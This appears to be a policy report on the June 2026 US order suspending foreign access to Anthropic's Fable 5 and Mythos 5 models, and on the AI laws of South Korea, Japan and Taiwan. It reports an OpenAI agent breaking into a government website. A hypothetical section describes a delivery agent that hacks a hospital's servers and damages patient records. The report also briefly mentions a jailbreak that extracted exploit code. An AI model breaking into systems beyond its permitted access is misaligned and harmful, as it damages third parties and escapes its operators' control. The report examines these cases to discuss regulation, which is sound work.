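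Export controls can still affect safety indirectly. If they slow Chinese developers, fewer companies will be able to train the most dangerous models at any given time, and governments will have longer to prepare. DeepSeek's R1 model shows how uncertain this delay is, because the company trained it on Nvidia H800 chips, which the US did not restrict until October 2023. The controls also do not slow the leading developers, which are mostly American and have unrestricted access to the hardware. Even if "public security" is broad enough to cover a dangerous AI model, as a Dutch minister might argue, the minister's licensing power applies to lithography machines leaving the Netherlands. The buyers are chip factories, which may serve hundreds of customers and do not train models.

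## The US order of June 2026 suspending foreign access to frontier models

In June 2026 the US government imposed an export control that barred foreign nationals for 18 days from using two models made by Anthropic, a San Francisco developer. It was the first export control to target specific AI models, as Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. The order did not distinguish allies from rivals, so it applied to Samsung and SK hynix, which supply the memory for American AI chips, as fully as to any company in China.

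### Who had access before the order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic considered a wide release too risky and instead shared the model with selected companies and institutions through its Project Glasswing programme. The aim was for them to repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. About 200 firms had access by early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

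Japan gained access to Anthropic's Mythos by negotiating with the US Treasury. Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had probably told the country's three largest banks on May 12 that they would receive the model. Two days later, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called the search for vulnerabilities "a race against time" (Jiji Press, *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*). At a press conference published by the Financial Services Agency (2026), Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said Washington had promised access to the Japanese government and trusted financial institutions. She was less sure of the timing, saying that "when they say two weeks, it sometimes turns into four weeks." The government and some banks had the model by June 5, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given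 access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).

In South Korea, Samsung, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a public body, joined Glasswing at about the same time. The Dutch government was more reluctant. On June 1, two of its members advised caution about using a non-European model to search government systems for flaws (van Weel and Aerdts, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd*). They argued that weaker models could often do the job, that the supplier would control access and conditions, and that the government could use AI to find flaws without tying itself to one supplier. The US order suspending foreign access came eleven days later and seemed to bear out their concern about who controls access.

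### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on June 12. It barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from accessing the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

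The official reason was national security. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Semafor also reported concern that a group linked to China had gained access, according to Nam (2026) in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*.

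Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter contained no details, that the bypass was narrow, and that other public models could find the same flaws. The company argued that perfect resistance to such bypasses, or "jailbreaks", is probably impossible today, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new frontier releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, though it later named the models that reproduced the results, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so others could check that claim. Its argument did not address the reported concern about the China-linked group.

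On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations listed as "trusted partners". The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still working with the government to expand access to Mythos 5 among other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

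Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions because Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose them, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It promised to give US agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to provide staff and computing power for testing, and to notify the agencies promptly of serious jailbreaks.

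In the same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, without an export order. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. An American review can therefore delay foreign users' access to a model even when no export control applies to them.

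### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment for China, according to Just Security. The letter to Anthropic covered nearly all foreigners, although it cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

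Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Someone who receives a model's weights has received the technology, but a user who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, and BIS has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though users can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23.

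These doubts offer other countries little protection, because the models became unavailable within hours of the letter. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights of such models stay in the United States and only access to their capabilities crosses the border. A control on models therefore takes effect much faster than a control on machines. If Washington stops sales of lithography equipment, Chinese factories still have the machines they already bought, whereas users of a hosted model lose it entirely when their access ends.

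### What a country loses with access

The economic cost in June was small. Aerdts (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*, told the Dutch parliament that Dutch companies were at no significant disadvantage, because good alternatives remained, including open models, and American users had lost access too. The point about American users was weaker by June 30, the date of the letter, because approved American organisations had been able to use Mythos 5 again for several days. The order also came only three days after Fable 5's launch, before many businesses could have depended on it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that companies that had built the model into internal tools or customer services could face interruptions, and that a replacement might need new checks on data handling and reliability.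 An order against a model in use for a year would cause far more of this disruption.

The order poses a harder problem for cyber defence. It cut off the Korean members of Glasswing and disrupted their work against AI-assisted attacks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*. The Dutch government believes weaker models can often find the same flaws. Anthropic's tests of the Amazon findings are consistent with this, but those flaws were relatively simple. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Microsoft and Google can use their access to repair software used worldwide, but a Korean bank or a Dutch port would have to search its own systems with a weaker model. The Dutch government concedes that a lasting lack of access could leave companies less able to find and fix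 their own vulnerabilities.

A foreign safety institute could also lose the ability to examine a model that people in its country will use. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the order made no exception for such work by foreign governments, even if their institutes had agreements with developers. Anthropic says the US testing body, CAISI, tested both the old and new safeguards, and on June 30 it promised American agencies early access. People in Seoul and Amsterdam could use Fable 5 as soon as it returned, but an institute in South Korea or the Netherlands would need Anthropic's cooperation to examine the next such model before release, and Washington could still block it.

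### Reactions in Seoul, Tokyo, Taipei and The Hague

South Korea's science ministry said it was verifying the facts and discussing possible responses, with the Office of National Security coordinating. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, urged the government to use the country's strength in chip manufacturing to secure its place as a trusted partner. By July the government had turned to a substitute, a Korean model that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, planned for protecting public bodies (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reported that fear of losing access to foreign models had sped up this work.

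On August 31, Ha Jung-woo warned that controls on the best models could return at any time and that countries with poorer access to them could fall behind (Nam 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha is the new vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy and previously led AI at the internet company Naver's cloud business.

Katayama's first worry, at a press conference on June 16, was that three days of worldwide availability might have increased the danger (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). She said Japan had not received a precise official explanation from Washington, and she wanted it to have most-favoured treatment if the United States was going to decide who learned what. She also wanted to speed up testing with a second, unnamed company that had kept its model on limited release, and she mentioned a project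 with OpenAI to develop defensive AI in Japan. Japan was asking for a better position within the American system, and its earlier success with Mythos gave it some reason to expect one.

Taiwan's government appears to have made no prominent public statement about the order. The Taiwanese commentator iamhlb wrote in *當 Fable 一夜被關掉* that American reviews of new models would happen again and that Taiwan was not represented when officials drew up the list of approved users.

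On August 31, the Dutch government confirmed to parliament that the Netherlands had received no warning, that Europeans had lost access through a purely American decision that they had no say in and could not appeal, and that Europe had no model of comparable quality (Aerdts, 2026, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*). The government said it would work with EU partners and "like-minded middle powers" to secure access. Asked how it was preparing for a future cut-off, it offered to brief parliament only in confidence. It said that organisations covered by a cybersecurity law in force since August 15 must have continuity plans, which should cover the possible loss of a frontier model, but it declined to write those plans for them.

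### Domestic model programmes

South Korea has the most ambitious programme of the four. Its national foundation model project is a contest among Korean developers for public support. The science ministry chose five teams in August 2025, with a budget of about 530 billion won ($390 million), and helps them with computing power, data and recruitment. The original target was 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. In the first round the ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user assessments. It eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026. Naver's use of a component from the Chinese company Alibaba broke the requirement to develop the model independently. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage went through.

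The target is hard to meet partly because the frontier keeps moving. By July 2026, no Korean developer was known to have reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Korean critics have asked whether the ministry evaluates the models properly, who will use the winning models, and whether those models can compete at all. Lim thinks they will struggle to replace the leading foreign models and sees the project mainly as a way to build up the Korean industry. Ha himself called for a review of whether the project was still viable, and left open replacing it with a new frontier project.

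Japanese companies such as Preferred Networks and NTT build smaller models that are strong in Japanese. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, instead built Fugu, a system that coordinates several frontier models made by others. This is cheaper than training a rival model, but Fugu would lose much of its value if the models' owners had to cut off Japanese users.

Taiwan's state-backed TAIDE project adapted early versions of its model from Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta that anyone can download. iamhlb argues that Taiwan should collect its own texts and develop its own tests, so that it can switch underlying models when a better or safer one appears. A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after the developer's government suspends foreign access, although it may have to wait months for an open equivalent of the newest closed models. The best open-weight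 models are Chinese, which creates a different political problem for Taipei.

The Dutch government funded GPT-NL, a Dutch-language model, with €13.5 million, and helps pay for an AI computing centre in Groningen. European projects such as OpenEuroLLM are larger. France and Germany are working with the European Commission on a public-private organisation to build advanced models, and the Netherlands has expressed conditional interest in it. The EU also has a €20 billion fund for its planned AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, but the Dutch government has refused to commit public money to bids for them because it wants the market to pay. This refusal is hard to reconcile with its insistence that Europe must urgently strengthen its own AI.

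### Do domestic models help with safety?

A domestic model gives researchers access to the weights, the training data and the people who built it, which foreign developers rarely offer. They can study how dangerous abilities emerge during training, or remove a safeguard and see what happens. Engineers who have trained a large model can also better judge a foreign developer's safety claims. A government can keep its own cyber-defence model running whatever Washington decides, which is the strongest argument for the narrower model that Seoul announced in July.

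Researchers can get much of this for less money by studying open-weight models that are closer to the frontier than anything the four countries have built. A weaker domestic model may lack the abilities that cause concern, in which case testing it would reveal little about Mythos 5. A national model project and a safety institute compete for some of the same engineers and chips, and the project has a stronger claim on them when officials judge it by how far it closes the gap with American models. There is no good evidence yet of how much money or staff any of the four countries has diverted in this way. The Netherlands had a more basic problem in August, because its government had not decided whether to have a safety institute.

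A programme that reached the frontier would change a country's position more, because the government would have a frontier developer under its own law. The programme would also add another company capable of building the models the government was worried about. The safety benefit of today's smaller programmes depends on ordinary budget decisions, such as whether the teams must give the national institute early access to their models and whether the institute gets a share of the computing power.

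## South Korea's AI Basic Act

Since January 22, 2026, South Korea's AI Basic Act has placed safety duties on companies that develop the largest AI systems. These duties also apply to foreign companies that serve Korean users, including those with models that Korean developers cannot yet match. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024 after merging nineteen bills. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act and also runs the national contest for Korean foundation models.

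The Act both promotes and regulates the AI industry. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's official list of articles (2026) includes seventeen on developing AI technology and industry and six on companies' duties. Most of the detail is in lower-level rules. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, an enforcement decree implements the statute's duties, ministry notices specify what companies must document and file, and non-binding guidelines add checklists and examples.

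In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), Sangchul Park blames many of the Act's flaws on the ministry's hurry to pass it. The chair of the committee that reviewed the final text urged colleagues to approve it first and fix any gaps by amendment. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is not a neutral observer, since he advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU's approach and later joined the presidential council that called for changes to the Act.

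### High-impact and high-performance AI

The Act regulates two classes of AI with similar names. The first, "high-impact" AI, depends on what a system is used for. CSET's English translation of the statute, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas of use, including energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, criminal investigations using biometric data, hiring and loan decisions, transport, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree. A system in one of these areas counts as high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, so even a small program that ranks job applicants could qualify.

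"High-performance" AI depends mainly on training compute. The decree sets three conditions, and a system must meet all of them, as 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, reports:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations in total to train it.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- It could have broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a total for the whole of training. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* incorrectly describes it as operations per second. No developer could reach that rate, because it would take 100 billion chips running at once, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

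| | High-impact AI | High-performance AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Area of use and possible effect on people | At least 10²⁶ training operations, plus the two other conditions |
| Articles | 33 to 35 | 32 |
| Example | Fully automated hiring software | A leading American general-purpose model |
| Main duties | Risk management, explanations, user protection, human oversight, record-keeping | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident monitoring, reporting to the ministry |

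A system can belong to both classes. If a company built a fully automated hiring service on a frontier model, the service would have to meet the rules for high-impact AI, and the model's developer would separately have to meet those for high-performance AI. Under the Act's transparency rules, companies must also tell users that a service runs on generative AI, whatever the model's size, and label its output.

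In practice, the high-impact class is smaller than the list suggests. The ministry's January 2026 guidelines limit the hiring category to fully automated hiring and the car category to cars that can drive themselves without human help in at least some conditions. Park reports that the ministry said few current uses apart from such cars would qualify.

### The duties for frontier models

Article 32 first requires developers of high-performance systems to identify, assess and reduce their systems' risks "throughout the entire AI lifecycle", in the translation that Park uses, so the work continues after release. A developer that learned during training that its model could find and exploit software flaws would have to judge how dangerous this was and add safeguards. If someone later found a way around those safeguards, as Amazon researchers did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the developer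 would have to assess the risk again.

The developer must also set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and submit the results of both tasks to the science minister. Article 32 does not require the minister to approve a model before release or the developer to publish what it submits, and it sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect next year, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

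The ministry can fill in some of this detail by notice. On the day the Act took effect, the ministry released safety guidelines on how to decide whether a system falls under Article 32, who is responsible for it, and how to assess and monitor its risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* (2026). But the notice that Article 32 requires was still a draft in August, when BSA, a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, commented on it. Developers therefore had legal duties for more than six months without final rules on how to carry them out.

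The Act reaches foreign systems that affect Korean users or the Korean market, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. A foreign company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these conditions, which Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) sets out:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won.
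- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million).
- Its AI products or services averaged more than 1 million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year.
- It has already received a fine for ignoring a corrective order.

The representative submits the company's safety results to the ministry and acts for the company on high-impact AI. This gives Korean officials someone under Korean jurisdiction, even if the model's developers are in California. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check whether they comply before launching a product in the country.

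### Which models reach the threshold

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of data used to train it can estimate its training compute. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. To process one token, a computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, it needs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model. The usual estimate is therefore:

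training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about one thirty-fifth of the Korean threshold, so Article 32 would not apply. The second example has 500 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation counts only those active ones:

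6 × (500 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations

This model exceeds the compute threshold by 5%, and Article 32 would cover it if it also met the other two conditions. With 33 trillion tokens instead of 35 trillion, the total would be 9.9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. The formula is not accurate enough to settle such a close case, so the developer would need its own computing records. The formula also covers only the main round of training, but the decree counts cumulative compute, so later rounds that improve a model's reasoning or behaviour could take it over the threshold.

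No Korean model is known to have reached the threshold, according to Schwab and colleagues, and the models that probably have are American. Park cites Epoch AI's estimates for two models from 2025, 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, though he calls such figures speculative. Newer flagship models from the largest American developers have probably passed the threshold too, but companies seldom publish the figures that would confirm it.

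The other two conditions make it harder to predict which models the law covers. GPT-4.5 easily exceeds the compute threshold, but its developer could now argue that it is no longer state of the art. That might be sensible, because the law would stop covering old models without anyone having to change the threshold. But a company could also argue that a newer model is not state of the art, or that its possible effects are not broad enough.

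The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Article 32 would not apply to a model that matched the frontier but was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, because a system has to meet all three conditions. Park argues for reconsidering the threshold because models now gain much of their ability from the computing they do while answering, which the decree does not count. However, a developer can calculate a compute figure before it finishes training, while a test of capabilities would have to wait until there was a model to examine.

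### Penalties and the grace period

Companies can face fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for three kinds of breach. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists them as failing to notify users that a service runs on AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order from the minister. The ministry could therefore fine a developer that neglected its risk assessment only if the developer disobeyed an order to correct the problem or suspend the activity, as Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* explains.

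The maximum fine of 30 million won is too small to deter a frontier developer. It would be 0.3% of AI revenue for a foreign company with 10 billion won in AI revenue, the threshold for having to appoint a representative, and 0.003% of total revenue for one with 1 trillion won in total revenue. A suspension order could cost a developer far more, because it might lose Korean customers, but the Act's penalty for ignoring the order is also a fine of at most 30 million won. The Act would work better against a company that wanted to keep good relations with the Korean government and Korean customers.

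The ministry has announced a grace period until at least January 22, 2027, during which it will not investigate, issue corrective orders or impose fines except in serious cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The duties have applied since the act took effect, but a developer that ignored Article 32 in 2026 would be unlikely to face any consequence unless serious harm resulted.

Politics may also limit enforcement against American companies. According to Park, the government carefully weighed the views of large US technology firms when it prepared the detailed rules. He attributes this to the alliance with Washington, the risk of a trade dispute, and South Korea's need for access to the best American technology. The US order in June gives Korean officials another reason to be cautious about making an American developer suspend its service.

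### The first year

According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), officials presented the Act's frontier safety duties as a world first when it took effect. The claim holds only for national laws, because California's law on frontier models had come into force three weeks earlier. In the Act's first year, South Korea has done more to support industry than to enforce the safety duties.

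The first amendments were mostly about promoting and spreading AI. The National Assembly passed them in December 2025, before the Act had taken effect, and the parts that needed detailed rules followed on July 21, 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the accompanying draft decree, which specified the AI products public bodies should consider first when buying, how ministries could use a state venture fund for AI start-ups, and how universities and companies could set up AI research institutes. The decree also added job seekers, farmers and women returning to work, among others, to the list of people who might need help with access to AI. None of these changes affected the duties for frontier models.

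In August the ministry confirmed that the country had no system for checking AI models before release (Money Today, *Can't verify safety before launch?*, 2026), although the national AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models. That month the government also announced national AI ethics principles, with three core values and seven guidelines but no penalties. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) cites an industry official who said companies already had to do most of what was in the principles.

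By November, lawyers were still unsure whom the Act covered. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports a Seoul seminar at which Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, discussed a bank that uses its own AI to assess loan applications. The Act applies to businesses that "provide" AI, so the bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses AI internally. It might then decide it need not tell applicants about the AI. Kang did not endorse this reading and wanted the government to rule it out, because applicants who do not know that AI assessed them can hardly challenge the result.

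It is just as unclear which systems count as high-impact AI. Kang asked whether the Act's wording on loan assessments extends to setting insurance premiums or trading shares automatically. Even if an employee makes the final decision after seeing an AI system's score, someone still has to work out how much the score influenced that decision. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but might fall outside the legal definition.

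The Act defines an AI developer as a business that develops and provides AI. A company that uses its most capable model only for its own research might therefore argue that Article 32 does not apply until it offers the model to customers. But the model could be stolen or act outside its instructions before then.

At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, said investigators may struggle to find out where an accident began because an AI agent can take many steps in a short time. He wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct what happened, and he called for clearer rules on how developers and operators share responsibility. He also thought the Act did too little to help victims obtain compensation. But he warned against adding rules before anyone had assessed their costs and benefits.

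The ministry does not appear to have publicly named any frontier model as covered by Article 32, and 김's November account of the law names none either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether developers have judged their own models to be covered and reported them privately, or have decided that the conditions do not apply.

### Too strict or too weak?

Business groups have criticised the Act as too broad. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that its definitions cover ordinary tools, that a compute threshold is a crude test, and that companies will spend their time on paperwork instead of showing that their systems perform safely. The Washington trade association CCIA (2025) objected to the draft rules on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments. Korean start-ups said they were unprepared and would find compliance a heavy burden. One lawmaker's bill to delay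 enforcement by three years failed to win support in committee.

Civil society groups made almost the opposite complaint, calling the regulation "virtually non-existent" when the ministry opened the draft decree for comment in November 2025 (Lee, 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*). Lawyers' and digital rights groups had wanted a law closer to the EU's, with outright bans on some uses of AI, but the Korean Act bans none.

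Their case is strongest on whom the Act protects. Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant using hiring software bought from a reseller, which bought it from the developer. Under the ministry's guidelines, the developer and the reseller have duties, but the "user" they must protect is the employer. The applicant benefits mainly from the impact assessment, which the Act only asks companies to make an effort to carry out. Park, who also considers the Act badly designed for industry, objects that "AI does not read contracts to decide whom to affect." He suggests that the ministry's history as a telecoms regulator, used to protecting a network's customers, may have contributed to the mistake.

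The presidential AI council partly agreed with both complaints. In its February 2026 action plan, it found the regulatory provisions unclear, unfair and hard to enforce. It told the ministry to reduce duplication and paperwork, but also to amend the Act to protect people affected by AI systems. The ministry has set up a task force on amendments. The amendments the council requested concern users, transparency and the division of duties between companies, not the compute threshold.

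Most of this dispute is about high-impact AI and labelling. The complaint of overreach is weak for frontier models, since no Korean developer is known to have reached the threshold and the few American companies above it can easily afford to comply. Those companies have a fairer complaint about vague conditions and unfinished rules. The complaint of weak protection applies much more clearly to frontier models. Article 32 does cover human life and safety in general, not just the customer's, but it relies on developers to assess themselves, and a company that defied the ministry would risk only a small fine.

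Australia, another middle power, is planning stricter rules than South Korea's. In September, OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website, and officials judged that the company had not disclosed enough. In November, the government announced plans for independent assessments, compulsory incident reports and a dedicated regulator, according to 김. It has not yet settled which companies the law will cover or when it will start. South Korea's law is already in force, and the ministry could use the Article 32 notice to require faster and more detailed reports. Larger fines or compulsory outside assessments would probably need a vote in the National Assembly.

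## The framework laws of Japan and Taiwan

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 and Taiwan's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, organise national AI policy but barely bind the companies that develop frontier models. South Korea requires those companies to assess their models and report the results, while officials in Japan and Taiwan mostly rely on voluntary cooperation. In November 2026 a Japanese government working group reported that some companies had not cooperated when asked, and the government is now drafting duties and penalties for providers of the most capable models.

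### Japan's AI Promotion Act

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act on May 28, 2025, and it came fully into force that September. Most of its 28 articles concern promoting AI, through research, shared computing facilities and data sets, training, education and international cooperation (Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025)). The Act defines AI very broadly and does not single out general-purpose or frontier models.

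The Act created an AI strategy headquarters in the Cabinet. The Prime Minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and all other ministers are members. The headquarters can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It can also ask private companies for cooperation when it finds this "particularly necessary".

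Its main task is to draft a basic plan for AI, which the Cabinet must approve and the Prime Minister must publish. The government adopted the first plan in December 2025 and had a draft revision ready about six months later, with models such as Anthropic's Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The draft called for closer work with foreign agencies and AI developers to counter misuse. The plan directs the government's own work and does not legally bind companies.

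Articles 7 and 16 matter most for developers. Under Article 7, any business that develops or provides AI products or services "must cooperate" with government measures, while universities and citizens only have to "endeavor" to do so. The article does not define cooperation and sets no deadline or penalty. Under Article 16, the government must collect information on AI and analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of it infringed citizens' rights and interests. The government can then give guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". Article 13 provides for guidelines in line with international norms, which in practice means the G7's Hiroshima Process.

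### A serious incident in Japan

Suppose a transport company in Osaka plans its deliveries with an AI agent built on an American developer's newest model. The agent cannot get into a hospital's booking system, so it breaks into the hospital's servers and damages patient records. The hospital cancels operations for two days. The developer has logs of the agent's actions and results from pre-release tests in which the model behaved similarly.

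The Act probably covers the developer. Its text does not mention foreign companies, but discussions in the Diet indicated that it should apply to them, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. But the Act does not require the developer to report the incident, so officials would probably hear of it first from the hospital, the police or the press.

Officials could then open an inquiry under Article 16. Its wording does not quite fit the case, because the transport company had a legitimate purpose and nobody told the agent to break in, but the article also allows more general studies. The officials would ask the developer for the logs and test results, and Article 7 would oblige it to cooperate. If its lawyers replied that the files contained trade secrets, the officials could ask again, and the headquarters could add its own request. Under the Act, they could not inspect the developer's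 offices, fine it, or order it to hand anything over.

The government could still advise the developer to add a safeguard and warn other hospitals. "Other necessary measures" is probably too vague to support an order to withdraw a model. Criminal law may not help much either, because no person intended the break-in.

Officials would have an even weaker legal basis for acting if the developer had noticed the behaviour in a test and nobody in Japan had been harmed. At the working group's first meeting, on October 28, 2026, one member pointed out that Article 16 presupposes that an infringement has already happened. It is unclear whether officials can request reports when there is only a risk of infringement.

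### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

Taiwan's government published a draft of the AI Basic Act for comment in July 2024, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs took over the bill the following year, according to TIPLO's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act clears legislature*. The Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, passed it on December 23, 2025. Under the Act's seven principles, as listed by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), AI should be sustainable and serve people's well-being, respect human autonomy, protect privacy and data, be secure and safe, work in ways that people can see and understand, treat people fairly, and leave someone accountable for the results. The ministry's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, presents these as principles for the government to follow when it promotes AI, so an American developer does not break the law by ignoring them.

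The National Science and Technology Council is the main authority under the Act, but the digital ministry is responsible for many operational tasks, according to IAPP. The Premier convenes a strategy committee of ministers, local leaders, experts and industry representatives. The committee meets at least once a year and can hold extra meetings in an emergency, according to GoTrust's *Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*.

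Most of the duties fall on public bodies, which must fund and promote AI, provide training, and prevent AI applications from infringing people's rights. They must also put the interests of minors first when they regulate AI products. According to the law firm Lee and Li, products the authorities classify as high-risk will have to carry clear warnings, and the government must establish rules on liability along with remedies, compensation or insurance.

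The main job of Taiwan's digital ministry is to classify risks. On July 7, 2026, it announced its AI Risk Classification Framework, which Tseng describes in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* as a rulebook for all government agencies. The framework covers civilian uses of AI. The ministry supplies the categories and methods, and the agencies responsible for particular sectors use them to identify risks and write rules. Companies will therefore deal with the framework mainly through the agencies that already regulate them.

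Much depends on those later rules. The ministry's list of future work includes risk-based regulations, standards and tools for evaluating AI, and data-sharing arrangements. Until agencies decide which products are high-risk and who pays when one causes harm, the Act's provisions on warnings and compensation will have little practical effect.

### The same incident in Taiwan

If the hospital were in Taichung, the Premier could call an emergency meeting of the strategy committee, and the digital ministry could advise other agencies. It would be less clear which agency should deal with the model. The health ministry oversees the hospital, but the hospital was not using the agent. The transport ministry might reasonably have treated delivery planning as a low-risk use. The danger came from the model's general ability to break into computers, which a classification based on sectors and uses can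 easily miss.

If an agency had classified the agent as high-risk, the product would have needed a warning, and future liability rules might help the hospital recover its costs. But neither the warning nor the liability rules would give officials access to the developer's logs or test results. To demand them, officials would need authority under another law, such as one on criminal investigations, and would then have to persuade or compel a company in California to comply.

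### Why the two governments avoided binding duties

In early 2024 the Japanese government signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A government study group then heard from 15 researchers, companies and others. In its interim report, summarised in *中間とりまとめ* (AI制度研究会, 2025), the group recommended that the government use a combination of existing laws and guidelines and keep examining whether it needed more.

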